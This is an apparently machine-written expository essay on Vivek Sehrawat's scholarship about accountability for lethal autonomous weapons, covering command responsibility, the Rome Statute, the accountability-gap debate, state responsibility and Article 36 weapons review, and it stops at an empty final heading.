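# Vivek Sehrawat on accountability, weapons review and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons

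## Sehrawat's work and the law it relies on

Vivek Sehrawat is an Indian scholar of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict (LOAC). He writes about drones and autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. His main question about AWS is who is accountable for an unlawful killing if a machine chose the target. A weapon can't stand trial the way a soldier who shoots a prisoner can, and the people who built it and switched it on may not have known what it would do.

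Sehrawat argues that states should regulate autonomous weapons and that responsibility has to stay with human beings. In *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility* (2021), he rejects punishing the machine as "inappropriate and impractical" and says treaties prohibiting these weapons are unworkable. He calls for new rules so that commanders and others know in advance what they will be held responsible for.

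### Career and writings

Sehrawat comes from the suburbs of Delhi and earned his doctorate in law at the University of Kansas in December 2017. His dissertation was on drones, targeted killing and privacy, with examples from Pakistan, Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, according to KU Law's *Drones and Security*, a 2019 profile in the school's magazine. He was then a visiting scholar at the University of California, Davis, and became an assistant professor at BML Munjal University, near Delhi. He has been an associate professor at Mahindra University since December 2021, according to his faculty page there, *Vivek Sehrawat*.

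Five of his publications matter here:

- "Autonomous Weapon System: LOAC and Other Legal Challenges" (February 2017) was his first article on the subject. He later cites it for the view that militaries are adopting autonomy to keep up with the pace of operations, and that genuine autonomy in weapons will probably stay rare for the foreseeable future.
- "Changing Horizon of Modern Weaponry in South Asia" (2018) is a book chapter surveying the law on the region's weapons.
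- *Drones and the Law* (2021) is the book that grew out of his doctoral research. Emerald, the publisher, spelled his name "Seharwat" on the title page. It dates the second chapter, *Legality of Drones under LOAC and International Law*, to November 2020.
- "Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility" appeared in the *Florida Journal of International Law*. The journal's cover sheet has February 2021, though his faculty page lists the article under 2019.
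- *Autonomous weapon systems and meaningful human control* (2025) takes up the idea that people must keep enough control over the use of force to judge it and answer for it.

This account relies mainly on the Florida article, and on the book for Sehrawat's view of drones. It covers the 2017 article only through what he attributes to it in the later Florida article.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

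Sehrawat studied drones before he turned to AWS, and he views them favorably. He told KU Law that the technology could be "a boon for the society", depending on how people handle it. In the book's introduction, he describes drone strikes as "spectacularly successful" at finding and killing enemies, and in the second chapter he treats the drone as one more component of the arsenal. He argues that drones are lawful and that they give armed forces better opportunities to comply with the law than they would otherwise have.

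The legal scholar Joshua Andresen disagrees. He argues that drones put more civilians at risk, because states use them in populated areas away from active fighting, where they could not lawfully or practically have used anything else. He therefore rejects the usual comparison with a cruise missile, since nobody would have fired one there. A drone can be more accurate than the alternatives and still lead to strikes that no one would otherwise have attempted, and a count of civilian deaths would have to include those strikes. The dispute also applies to AWS, because Sehrawat repeats the precision argument in the Florida article. Following the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, he gives the humanitarian advantages of precise weapons as a reason against prohibiting AWS.

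Sehrawat's view of drones depends on a person being at the controls. In the book he writes that people's intentions will decide whether drones serve "progress or cataclysm", which makes sense for a tool that somebody is using. He sees AWS as a break from this because, he writes, an onboard computer chooses the targets and no human is in the loop, whereas the Predator and the Reaper, the best-known American armed drones, are remote-controlled. An aircraft that can fly itself may still be a drone under some of the definitions he collects in the book. If it flies itself to a village and then waits for a person to decide whether to fire, it is, for his purposes, still a drone rather than an AWS.

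Sehrawat sorts weapons by how much the human does, using three categories from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that calls for a ban. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction.

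Sehrawat keeps Human Rights Watch's wording almost exactly but replaces "robots", which Human Rights Watch used for everything from remote-controlled drones upward, with "AWS". His list therefore classifies a Predator, which fires only when its crew decides to, as a human-in-the-loop AWS, two pages after he has said that it isn't an AWS. This is awkward because he complains in the same introduction that no scholar has coherently defined autonomy in weapons from the standpoint of command responsibility. The inconsistency probably does little harm to his argument, since he then narrows the article to human-out-of-the-loop weapons, which he considers the most dangerous because they remove human deliberation and doubt from the decision entirely.

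The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is less clear. Human Rights Watch discusses the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its report quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says the operator really has only a veto and about half a second to use it. Few people will overrule a computer that quickly, so Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" both for out-of-the-loop weapons and for those supervised so little that they are effectively out of the loop. In a review of the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes human-supervised weapons. An American officer and Sehrawat can therefore mean different sets of weapons by "AWS".

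Sehrawat also assumes that AWS "are not illegal weapons" and that armed forces may use them in certain circumstances. He acknowledges scholars who argue that no AWS can meet the requirements of IHL, but he doesn't try to refute them and sets the issue aside to write about responsibility. That is a fair way to limit an article, but it affects the answer. If the critics are right, the first unlawful act is the decision to deploy the weapon, and a human being makes that decision. The hard cases arise under his assumption, when a commander lawfully deploys a lawful weapon and it then kills the wrong people.

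### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Whether a killing in war is unlawful depends largely on three rules. An attack can kill civilians without breaking any of them, so the question of who is responsible for a violation arises only when one has been broken.

Distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a soldier who must read a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy, and wrote in 2012 that a robot could not do this. That claim was partly a forecast about technology, and Sehrawat's starting assumption implies that at least some AWS can comply with the rule in some settings.

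Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would fail the test. The rule has no formula, and two conscientious officers may weigh the same facts differently.

Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing means and timing that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack when new facts show that it would be unlawful. Sehrawat retells a case that illustrates this, though he uses it to make a point about human judgment in command. An Israeli battalion commander had orders to detain three suspected terrorists in Nablus. As he approached the city, his intelligence officer reported that school-age children surrounded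 the men. The commander cancelled the mission, reasoning that he could carry it out later. This was an arrest operation, not an airstrike, but it shows that precaution requires someone who takes in late information and can stop the operation.

### Command responsibility

Sehrawat's main legal tool is command responsibility, the doctrine that makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. His historical examples all involve human subordinates. In 1439 Charles VII of France issued an ordinance that made captains answer for offences by members of their companies, including when the offender escaped through the captain's negligence. In 1474 a tribunal in the Holy Roman Empire convicted the knight Peter von Hagenbach of murder, rape and other crimes that he should have prevented, although it did not expressly rely on the doctrine. Prosecutors first used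 the doctrine formally after the Second World War, and the statutes of the later international tribunals clarified it.

He lists three elements, and a prosecutor has to prove all of them:

1. A superior had effective control over subordinates.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinates were about to commit or had committed international crimes such as war crimes.
3. The superior failed to take reasonable and necessary measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them.

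The second element covers more than actual knowledge. According to an advisory sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a superior who fails to keep himself informed can also be liable. But command responsibility is not strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, according to the same sheet. The law requires only steps within the superior's power. A colonel whose troops murder prisoners is criminally responsible if he ignored warning signs, or if he found out afterwards and did nothing, but not simply because the troops were his.

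A colonel who orders the murders is in a different legal position because he has acted, whereas the first colonel failed to act. ICRC's *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes the two, holding commanders responsible for war crimes that follow from their orders and "as well" for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. Sehrawat also makes this distinction, calling ordering "direct" command responsibility and failing to act "indirect" command responsibility. Putting both under one name is a choice of label, but it causes problems when he discusses the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC).

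### Article 25 and Article 28 of the Rome Statute

In discussing command responsibility under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, Sehrawat accurately quotes Article 25(3)(b), under which a person is liable if they order, solicit or induce a crime that occurs or is attempted. But this covers only what he calls "direct" responsibility. He never cites Article 28, which, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes, covers commanders who fail to act. The omission may stem from his source, since his footnote leads to the ICRC's database page on customary Rule 152, which concerns orders to commit war crimes. He then quotes customary Rule 153, the correct rule on failure to prevent or punish, so only his account of the treaty leaves out that kind of liability.

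The two articles differ in ways that matter for AWS:

| | Ordering a crime | Failing to prevent or punish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rome Statute | Article 25(3)(b) | Article 28 |
| Customary rule | Rule 152 | Rule 153 |
| What the superior did | Gave an order | Failed to act |
| Mental state at the ICC | Intent and knowledge | Military commanders: knew or should have known. Other superiors: knew or consciously disregarded clear information |
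| Link to the crime | The crime occurs, or someone attempts it | The crime results from the superior's failure to exercise proper control |

The omission matters most for the mental state. Later in the article, Sehrawat writes that nobody can hold a commander criminally responsible without proving an intention to commit a crime. That is defensible as a rough description of liability for ordering a crime. But Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge only "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 provides otherwise. A military commander who should have known what his forces were doing can be guilty without having intended any of it. Sehrawat's own second element already covers this with "constructive knowledge", so the article contradicts itself on a point that decides cases.

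The ICC's "should have known" standard may be stricter on commanders than the customary "had reason to know". Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* treats the two as separate standards, and many lawyers read the ICC's version as covering a commander who had no warning only because he never looked for one. On that reading, someone in charge of an AWS could have a duty to find out how the weapon behaves before relying on it. Sehrawat leaves this point out, though it could have strengthened an argument for keeping humans responsible.

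Article 28 would also have been difficult for Sehrawat to apply, because it makes superiors liable for crimes that their forces or subordinates commit. Article 25, in the wording of Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, limits the court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings. An AWS is under a commander's control in the everyday sense, but it isn't a person, and it has no intent or knowledge with which to commit a crime. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander can't be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent one.

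## Which people can be held responsible: commanders, programmers and manufacturers

Command responsibility can't make a commander guilty of failing to prevent a machine's crime if machines can't commit crimes. Scholars disagree about how much this matters, since there are other ways to convict somebody. Sehrawat draws on both sides, often second-hand, and misreports one of them.

### The accountability gap and its critics

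An accountability gap exists when a serious violation occurs and no court could lawfully hold any person responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create one. As Schieman summarizes the argument in a preprint on lethal robots, nobody could justly hold the engineers, the commanders or the machine accountable for a war crime the machine committed. Sparrow concludes that no autonomous weapon can satisfy the laws of war, insofar as they require someone to answer for unjustified killings. His claim is about justice, so finding an officer whom a court would convict doesn't refute it, because the conviction could still be unjust.

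Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, makes the legal version of the argument. It concludes that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability. There are exceptions, such as a person who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. The concern is attacks by these weapons on civilians that nobody intended or foresaw.

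Sehrawat writes that, according to Human Rights Watch, "three human actors can be held responsible": commanders, programmers and manufacturers. He cites an unpublished master's thesis for this. Human Rights Watch (2012) had written nearly the opposite, that trying to hold any of the three responsible "presents significant challenges". Sehrawat then credits unnamed "opponents" with finding flaws in each candidate, although Human Rights Watch had set out those flaws itself. The error is odd because he later cites Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* directly and repeats its conclusion that existing legal mechanisms are inadequate.

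Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, disagrees. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), he says the gap rests on "a false premise", because a human can be responsible for a weapon's actions without controlling the particular engagement. A person who programmed a weapon to commit war crimes would be accountable for doing so. He thinks it more likely that an operator would send a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix. That operator would have committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as would a commander who ordered the attack. A commander who knew of it and did nothing would also be criminally responsible.

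Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, replied directly to *Mind the Gap* in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He accepts that nobody can "guarantee" accountability but finds "sufficient legal tools" to pursue it when appropriate. Armin Krishnan, whom Sehrawat quotes from a 2009 book, blames the manufacturer if the robot strays outside its specified parameters and the commander if someone uses it where its use is illegal.

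The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both would convict a deliberate wrongdoer. In Schmitt's example, the operator is guilty because the weapon could never distinguish civilians. But if the weapon fails once after passing its tests and can usually distinguish them, there is no obvious defendant under Schmitt's reasoning. Under Krishnan's, the only defendant is a manufacturer whose "fault" may be an honest mistake in the code.

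### A civilian convoy

In a hypothetical case, an army sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a road and destroy enemy supply trucks. Families fleeing a village in borrowed trucks drive down the road in a column. The weapon classifies them as a military convoy and kills 30 people. The colonel who ordered the patrol did not know the families were there.

Sehrawat applies the three elements of command responsibility to cases like this. The first requires a superior to have effective control over a subordinate. If the colonel is the superior, the weapon has to be the subordinate, and Sehrawat objects that someone would then have to punish the weapon. Human Rights Watch sees a more basic problem, which is that a weapon can't commit the underlying crime. Effective control is also doubtful, because the tribunals define it as a "material ability" to prevent or punish. If the weapon fires too fast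 for anyone to intervene, or the radio link fails, the colonel has formal authority over it but lacks that ability.

The second element is knowledge. Sehrawat says only that it would be difficult to show that the commander knew. Human Rights Watch uses a standard under which the commander must have had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Suppose the same model had fired on a bus in another district a month earlier. Human Rights Watch leaves open whether the colonel would be on notice about that one weapon or about every weapon with the same programming. The second answer seems better, because two weapons running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what the soldier next to him will do.

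It is harder to hold the colonel responsible for the first attack. Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon could commit repeated unlawful acts before any human was on notice and had a duty to stop it. A human soldier who did the same would be responsible from the first act. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard might oblige the colonel to investigate sooner, but it would still require a subordinate who had committed a crime.

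The third element is a failure to take reasonable and necessary measures. Sehrawat says the measure that would prevent offenses is "to ban the AWS or to punish the developer". A colonel can do neither, but the law requires only steps within his power. He can ground the weapon, keep it away from roads that civilians use, or report the fault. If he had heard about the bus and done none of these things, his inaction would satisfy the third element. This element is therefore easier to satisfy than Sehrawat suggests, though the case would still fail without the first.

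He also suggests treating the programmer as the subordinate, which would make it possible to punish the commander. The programmer is at least a human being who can form an intent. In Schmitt's fuller version, the programmer's superior is liable if he knew or should have known that the programmer had set the weapon up to commit war crimes, but did nothing to stop its use. But the programmer in the convoy case made a mistake, which isn't a war crime. He may also work for a company and have finished the job before the colonel took command, in which case the colonel never had effective control over him. The suggestion works for few people other than a military technician who deliberately widens the target list the night before a mission.

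A better way to hold a commander responsible doesn't require a subordinate. Following the lawyers Nikolas Stürchler and Michael Siegrist, Sehrawat writes that a commander who fails to control an AWS may directly violate his own duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The charge would concern the colonel's own conduct, including what he knew about the road and the weapon when he sent it. This is probably the most useful idea in Sehrawat's analysis, though he gives it only one sentence.

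The Nablus case, which Sehrawat takes from the legal scholar Amos Guiora, is an example of such a decision that the commander could still change. The Israeli officer considered going ahead with the arrests whatever happened to the children, or playing "cat and mouse" with the suspects, before he cancelled the arrests. Sehrawat garbles the reasoning when he writes that collateral damage "did not outweigh" the benefits of the arrests, which would be a reason to proceed.

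His point about responsibility holds despite the slip. If the officer had gone ahead and children had died, investigators could have identified a person who knew about the children and had considered an alternative. The colonel made his decision before the families reached the road. Still, one careful officer is weak evidence of how officers generally behave, and the case can't show whether humans or machines would kill fewer civilians.

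### Programmers, manufacturers and the machine

The case for holding a programmer liable is clearest when he meant to do harm. Sehrawat says that someone who intentionally programs an AWS to commit war crimes is liable even if he did the work in peacetime, as long as the weapon carries out the crimes during an armed conflict. He says the same of a programmer who knowingly deploys a weapon that can't satisfy the rule of distinction. Even then, proof may be difficult because the people involved can blame each other. Human Rights Watch points out that the operator and the programmer both give the weapon something like orders, and that many people may have written the program.

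Sehrawat worries that even the manufacturer may struggle to find out what went wrong if a chip fails or the software has a problem. He also discusses how consumers in the United States and elsewhere can bring civil suits for defective design, faulty manufacture or inadequate warnings. Some scholars think similar suits would push companies to build safer weapons.

The convoy's families would find it very hard to bring a lawsuit in an American court. According to Human Rights Watch, US courts protect a military contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not conceal a known danger. Courts also reject claims that arise from combat. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, this rule protected both the US government and the manufacturer of the air-defense weapon.

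Even without these immunities, the families would still have to prove a defect. The deaths of thirty civilians would not prove one, because a weapon that works as designed may lawfully kill civilians in a proportionate attack. American courts also appear not to have applied the doctrine of manufacturing defects to software. To prove that the design was defective, the families might have to compare the weapon with a safer alternative, and there may be no similar weapon on the market.

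According to Sehrawat, Dunlap complains that this discussion is more about the complexity of American litigation than the law of weapons. The complaint has some merit. Human Rights Watch reasons that if victims can't win in a country so friendly to plaintiffs, they are unlikely to win elsewhere, but a country can be friendly to plaintiffs in general and still make it hard to sue its armed forces. Even if Dunlap is right, though, the families still have no court to hear their case. Krishnan's rule has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer might owe nothing even if everyone agreed it was at fault. Human Rights Watch also considers a fund that would pay victims without any proof of fault, but this would not hold anyone responsible for the deaths.

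Sehrawat reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro expects AWS to become responsible for their own actions eventually, but Sehrawat rejects the idea. A machine has no criminal intent, and the usual reasons for punishment, such as deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation, don't apply well to robots. Incapacitation applies best, since someone can switch the weapon off, but that is closer to a product recall than to punishment.

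Sehrawat confuses matters by citing a British definition under which an autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction", since this refers to what the commander wants. A weapon might work out that its commander wants a bridge left standing and still have no intent of its own for a court to judge. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* notes that mines are among the oldest autonomous weapons, since they go off without human oversight. People can ask who laid a mine, and where, without deciding whether the mine had intentions.

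### Negligent killing and war crimes

Human Rights Watch argues that under international criminal law, a person is directly responsible for a robot's criminal acts only if he deployed it intending to commit a crime. It discusses negligence separately, as a matter for civil suits. Dunlap responds that carelessness can also be a crime under US military law, and Sehrawat adopts this argument.

The main authority is the Court of Military Appeals' decision in *United States v. Kick*, which *United States v. Reitz* dates to 1979. Sehrawat quotes a passage describing a "special need in the military" to punish killings that result from simple negligence, because service members so often handle weapons, explosives and vehicles. He attributes the passage to the Court of Military Appeals, which was quoting the Army Court of Military Review. The passage concerns negligent homicide under Article 134 of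 the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces.

Sehrawat also cites Article 119, on manslaughter, which covers unintended killings by "culpable negligence", a more serious form of carelessness. The two offenses are separate, and the defendant in *United States v. Smith*, an Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals case, had been convicted of both after hitting a woman with his car. *Reitz* also involved a private vehicle. Neither case resembles a decision about targets in war, where some killings are lawful, so Sehrawat would need more argument to apply these offenses to the convoy.

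Dunlap is still right that a crime doesn't always require intent, and Human Rights Watch was wrong to treat negligence as purely civil. If an American colonel skipped the test report's warning that the weapon confused farm trucks with military ones, a military prosecutor might have a case. But the US military code doesn't apply to other countries' officers, and it covers few civilian engineers. The armed forces that chose and used the weapon would also handle the prosecution.

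A conviction for negligent homicide would not be a conviction for a war crime either. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts* that war crimes must be committed "willfully", meaning intentionally or, for some violations, recklessly. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and she thinks nobody should be criminally liable when that happens. Sehrawat quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, through Crootof, to distinguish recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen, from ordinary negligence, which means failing to think about it. He places this quotation directly after his discussion of Article 119 and doesn't mention that it weakens his argument there.

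If the colonel knew that the weapon often mistook farm trucks for military ones and sent it anyway, he was reckless and may have committed a war crime. If he never read the warning, he was negligent, which might be enough for an American court-martial but not for a war crime under Crootof's standard. If he read everything and found no warning, he has probably committed no crime at all. US military law can therefore narrow the gap for American forces, but it doesn't close it in the last case, which is the one that worries Human Rights Watch.

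### Contradictions in Sehrawat's argument

Sehrawat says in one section that nobody can hold a commander criminally responsible without proving intent to commit a crime, but in the next he says that Human Rights Watch "wrongly thinks that intent must be present". He also urges states to punish commanders, designers and programmers "for the acts of AWS", but later calls criminal punishment for programmers and manufacturers "challenging and unreasonable".

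Read charitably, Sehrawat describes present law in some places and proposes new law in others, and he does say that autonomous weapon systems (AWS) need a new legal framework. This reading helps resolve the contradiction about punishment. He takes the word "unreasonable" from Human Rights Watch, which applies it to punishing people who might not have intended or even foreseen the harm. A new statute wouldn't make that any fairer, but under one, a designer could be punished for breaking a published safety standard, and Sehrawat does propose standards of care. The designer would then be punished for his own conduct, which doesn't quite match the phrase "for the acts of AWS".

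The reading doesn't help defend what he says about intent, because *Kick* and Article 119 are existing law. If he means that international law requires intent and American law doesn't, his main criticism of Human Rights Watch fails, because it was also describing international criminal law when it stressed intent. He would be left with the narrower complaint that it overlooked criminal negligence in national law.

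### Honest mistakes and human approval

Sehrawat doesn't consider an objection later raised by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that the accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. According to Heller (2023), a soldier who attacks a vehicle while genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank has made a mistake, not committed a war crime. If a helicopter crew made the same honest mistake about the convoy, the families would have no criminal defendant either.

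This is a serious problem for the gap argument, though it doesn't make the two cases identical. Investigators can question the crew and may discover that someone had doubts and fired anyway. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department center, replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too. It also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, from accountability, which requires a human who must answer for it. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) is more pessimistic, because even a system's developers may be unable to understand how it turns inputs into outputs. A log might show that the weapon classified a farm truck as military but not why, and it wouldn't establish who should have prevented the error.

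Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap exists but does not consider it inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly, partly because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and partly because errors increasingly involve both people and software. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that he doubts he and Bo will ever agree on the weapons' potential.

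Bo's analysis of criminal law goes further than Sehrawat's. Sehrawat looks among the people involved for one with the necessary intent, while Bo first asks whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the commander's act at all. She expects prosecutors to focus more on failures of supervision, and on whether people knew of a risk or could have foreseen it. Foreseeability would also help decide whether a developer or user caused the deaths, although an opaque system could make that test impossible to apply. These are predictions, since as of 2025 nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AWS or another AI targeting system.

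She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. In aviation, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Sehrawat's call to punish people for what an AWS does carries the same risk.

Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't remove these problems, because the approval may involve little judgment. Bo cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male.

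If a person approved the target, investigators have someone to question, which they may not have after an attack by an AWS. But an officer who honestly relied on a wrong recommendation would be in much the same position as Heller's soldier with the tank, unless a prosecutor could show that the officer had seen warnings about the system.

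## State responsibility, weapons review and human control

An officer who honestly relied on a wrong recommendation may have committed no crime, but his government could still owe the victims compensation. State responsibility is a state's non-criminal liability for breaches of international law attributable to it. It doesn't require anyone to identify a guilty individual, so it is an obvious option when criminal cases fail, but Sehrawat discusses it in little more than a page.

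### When a state is liable

Sehrawat takes his test from the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Applied by analogy to AWS, the test is whether an act is attributable to the state and breaches an international obligation. He credits the analogy to the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, but his footnote cites an article by Jessica Malekos Smith in the *Harvard Kennedy School Review*.

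He joins the two conditions with "or", which must be a slip, since the law requires both and his own example uses both. With "or", a state would be liable for lawfully destroying an enemy tank, because the act is attributable to it. He also didn't really need the analogy, because the manual only applies to cyber operations a general rule that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001 for wrongful acts of every kind. That rule already covers autonomous weapons.

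Sehrawat gives the example of an AWS that malfunctions in a foreign combat zone and kills innocent civilians. He first attributes the act to the state employing the weapon, then holds that state accountable for breaching its obligation to protect the civilians. Attribution is easy if the state's armed forces were using the weapon, because a state is responsible for what its forces do.

Sehrawat's phrase "the act of an AWS" makes attribution sound harder than it is. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines theories that would treat a strike as the weapon's own act for the purpose of legal responsibility. But a strike can be attributed to the state more simply, through the human decision behind it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If that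 human is a soldier on duty, the decision is attributable to the state.

Sehrawat's second step moves too fast, because he treats the deaths themselves as the breach, although some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. Suppose the army in the convoy case had test results showing that the weapon confused farm trucks with military ones, and sent it down the road anyway without checking who was travelling there. The state would probably have failed to take feasible precautions, and the families wouldn't have to show which officer should have read the results. But if the weapon had passed every sensible test and then failed for the first time, the government could argue that it had breached no obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is liable for an honest mistake of this kind.

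Sehrawat reports two limits on state liability from Heyns's (2014) paper for an ICRC expert meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems*. The liability is not criminal, and although a state may have to stop its unlawful conduct and pay compensation, this has not often happened for violations of IHL. Heyns adds that making a government pay may not serve the purposes of punishing a person, such as retribution. Sehrawat also miscopies Heyns's reference to wrongful acts attributable to states as acts "attributable to AWS".

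The case of the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 illustrates both limits. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The families had waited eight years, and the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

### What Sehrawat says about review

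A state can also be at fault before the weapon fires. Sehrawat writes that a state will be responsible if it deploys an AWS "without adequately testing and reviewing" it. He takes this from a 2017 chapter by Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This basis for responsibility could help the convoy's families, because they could ask what the army did before it fielded the weapon instead of reconstructing what the software did on the day. They would still have to connect the inadequate testing to the deaths.

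The 2021 article has almost nothing else on review. It mentions the "obligation of weapons review" once more, in a sentence adapted from Heyns, but never names the provision that creates the obligation, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Sehrawat had already covered the subject in his 2018 chapter on South Asia, which examines the review mechanisms that various treaties set up for new weapons, including biological and chemical arms, lasers and antipersonnel mines, and discusses the regulation of drones and AWS. The chapter's references include Article 36 and the ICRC's 2006 guide to conducting reviews. He could have used this material in 2021 to explain "adequately", the word on which his rule about untested weapons depends.

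### How an Article 36 review works

Article 36 obliges every state party to review its new weapons, whether it builds or buys them. The duty already applies while a state is studying or developing a weapon, so a government should start the review while its engineers can still change the design. It must review the weapon again if a later modification alters the weapon's function or effects.

The reviewers must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". They look first for a rule against that particular kind of weapon, such as the bans on chemical and biological arms. They then apply the general rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. With an autonomous weapon, they must also ask whether the people using it could still comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.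 They base these judgments on the weapon's intended and expected use, because someone can misuse almost any weapon.

If the law would prohibit every use of a weapon, the state can't lawfully field it and has to redesign or abandon it, but the state can adopt it with restrictions if only some uses would be prohibited. A state might approve the convoy weapon for a closed military zone in the desert but not for any road that civilians use. Article 36 sets no penalty for ignoring the result of the review and doesn't require a state to show it to anyone. A negative finding still matters because the underlying rules would make the weapon's use unlawful anyway.

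Several major military powers, including the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, though China and Russia are. Article 36 therefore doesn't bind Sehrawat's own country by treaty, so it matters more whether a duty exists under customary law.

The best argument for a customary duty to review weapons is that a state can't reliably avoid using unlawful weapons unless it checks them first. The ICRC calls review a critical tool for every state, whether or not it is a party to the Protocol. But custom requires general practice that states accept as law, and few states are known to carry out formal reviews. The US Defense Department began requiring them in 1974, before the Protocol existed, but a government can follow such a policy for decades without accepting that it is legally required to.

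In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), including India and the United States, endorsed a principle that states must make this determination "in accordance with" their obligations under international law. That wording does not specify what obligations a state outside the Protocol has. A customary duty to check a weapon before using it is easier to defend than one that includes every requirement of Article 36, such as starting the review at the study stage.

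### Why autonomous weapons are hard to review

A reviewer can learn most of what matters about a rifle by testing it on a firing range, because a soldier will decide later whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge whether the attack is lawful before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will strike or when. Davison concludes that the review must require a very high level of confidence in how the weapon will behave.

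Sehrawat distinguishes predictability, knowing how a weapon will function and with what effects in any given circumstances, from reliability, knowing how consistently it will function as intended. If a weapon hit military trucks in every trial, its reviewers would have good evidence that it was reliable in those trials, but they could still have little basis for predicting what it would do with a farm truck full of furniture on an ordinary road.

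More testing helps only up to a point. In a discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, the Swedish defense researcher Martin Hagström said that autonomous weapons cannot be perfectly predictable and soon become unpredictable outside the setting they were designed for. He still considered extensive testing and competent operators important. Peacetime trials may also miss problems that arise in war. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, enemy countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, and considers AWS inherently less reliable in armed conflict as a result.

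Some weapons may also change after a state has approved them. If machine learning alters how a system selects or attacks targets, the ICRC says the state must review it again. That is manageable when engineers can hold back an update until the lawyers finish. It is hard to see how it would work for a weapon that learns during a mission, because the approval would cover a version that no longer exists. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a reissue of the position paper with a new summary, treats such systems as potentially indiscriminate by nature if their users can't understand or predict them, and a reviewer who agreed would have to reject the weapon outright.

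States conduct their own weapons reviews and mostly don't publish them, so outsiders can rarely tell how well a review was done. In a 2013 UN report excerpted in ICRC's online casebook, Heyns described the process as "internal introspection, not external inspection", based on good faith. Sanders and Copeland (2020) note in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that state practice is limited and that no standard methods exist. This is a problem for Sehrawat's rule because, without a common standard for an adequate review, a government that did a poor one can insist that it met its obligation. Switzerland supports the development of standard methods and test protocols, according to *Conventional weapons*, a page from its foreign ministry (FDFA).

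### Whether review is enough

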